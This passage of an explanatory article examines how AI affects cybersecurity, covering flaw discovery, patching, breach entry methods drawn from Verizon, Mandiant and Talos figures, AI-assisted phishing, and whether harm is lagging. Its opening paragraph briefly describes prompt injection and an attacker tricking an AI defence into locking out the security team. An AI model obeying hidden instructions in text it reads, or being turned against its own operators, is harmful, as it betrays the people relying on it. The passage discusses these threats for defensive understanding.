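New flaws may not become rarer, because AI also makes software much cheaper to write. AI products are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Schneier is unsure whether anyone will ever solve this problem. Attackers can target AI defences too. Withers describes how an attacker might trick a system that cuts off suspicious users into locking out the security team.

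He also asks whether a stronger AI finds every flaw that a weaker one does. If so, defenders who scan with the strongest model and fix what it finds have little to fear from attackers with older models. But if each model misses different flaws, as human researchers do, even an old open-weight model could find something the best one missed, and defenders would need to scan with several models.

There is less reason for optimism about installing patches, because better AI does little to reduce the need for planned outages or make up for missing staff. AI will therefore probably give defenders the advantage in browsers and cloud services well before it does in hospitals or factories.

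### Attacks that need no software flaw

Attackers can also steal a password or persuade an employee to let them in. The table shows how common the main methods were in two large collections of cases. The Verizon figures cover breaches up to November 2025 and exclude those that began with a mistake or an insider's misuse. Mandiant's overall figures for 2025 come from Kutscher, and its figures for attacks on cloud systems come from SecurityWeek.

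| How the attack began | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing (by email only, for Mandiant) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Voice phishing, or an invented story | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen passwords or other credentials | 13% | Not given | 16% |

Most of these attackers could therefore still get in the same way even if software had no flaws. The attackers behind Verizon's 31% would have to find another method, and if half of them succeeded, breaches would fall by only about 15%. The fall could be larger, because some intruders who start with a stolen password later use a flaw to get further.

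CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with credential abuse. Some of those attackers must have got in another way, perhaps through a software flaw, and then used stolen passwords to go further.

The shares also change quickly. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that attackers exploited public-facing applications in over 60% of its cases in the third quarter of 2025, up from less than 10% the quarter before. Most of the jump came from flaws in one Microsoft product, SharePoint. The share fell to nearly 40% in the next quarter and 18% in early 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026). Talos attributes that drop partly to emergency patches, so defenders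 can block a common method of attack fairly quickly when the danger is obvious.

Phishing then became the most common entry method, starting over a third of the cases in early 2026 and just over half in the following quarter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (2026). This is what one would expect if attackers switch methods when one becomes harder, although phishing's share could also have risen because other attacks became rarer, without any increase in phishing.

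AI also makes it easier to deceive people. Withers wrote in 2025 that experts generally thought this was where AI had helped attackers most, because it writes convincing messages without the spelling mistakes that used to be common. Attackers are moving from email to phone calls and text messages, which had a typical success rate 40% higher than email in Verizon's data on simulated attacks.

Schneier expects better software to push attackers towards users in this way, and sees that as progress of a kind. But defenders then lose one of their main advantages, which is that a software company can remove a flaw for every customer with one update. No update will stop every employee from believing a caller who claims to be from the IT department. The closest equivalent is to make the deception useless, for example with sign-in methods that leave no password to steal. That would stop many attacks,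 but not one in which the attacker tricks an authorised employee into making a payment.

### Discovery and harm

So far, AI has affected the discovery of flaws much more than the harm attackers do, as far as anyone can measure. Disclosures more than doubled in 2026, while attackers used only a small share of the flaws. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in break-ins through flaws more on slow patching than on AI. Verizon also found that attackers mostly used AI to build familiar kinds of malware. In less than 2.5% of its observations, AI had helped with a technique with at most one known earlier example.

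One explanation is that most criminals already had enough software flaws to exploit and were held back by the other tasks an attack requires. If so, harm could stay limited even as models improve, until AI takes over those tasks too.

Alternatively, the harm may not have reached the statistics yet. Verizon's data end before the strongest models appeared. Intruders also go unnoticed for a median of 14 days, according to Mandiant's figures for 2025, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities. If spies used Kimi K3.1 Pro to break in on the day it was released, 23 October 2026, a victim who took 122 days to notice would find out on 22 February 2027. On its present timetable, Verizon would probably not include the case until its 2028 report.

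Attackers may also be holding back. Maschmeyer suggests that as AI defences learn to recognise attackers' methods, some groups will save those methods for one very large attack instead of using them in many small operations. If so, a year with few attacks would be poor evidence of safety.

The figures up to mid-2026 fit both explanations, but the two imply different outcomes for 2027, when many more attackers will have had strong models for months. If harm is only lagging, the number of victims should rise steeply, even if the number of exploited flaws does not. If the limit is the other work criminals have to do, the number of victims should rise slowly, and mostly where AI agents can carry out the whole attack.
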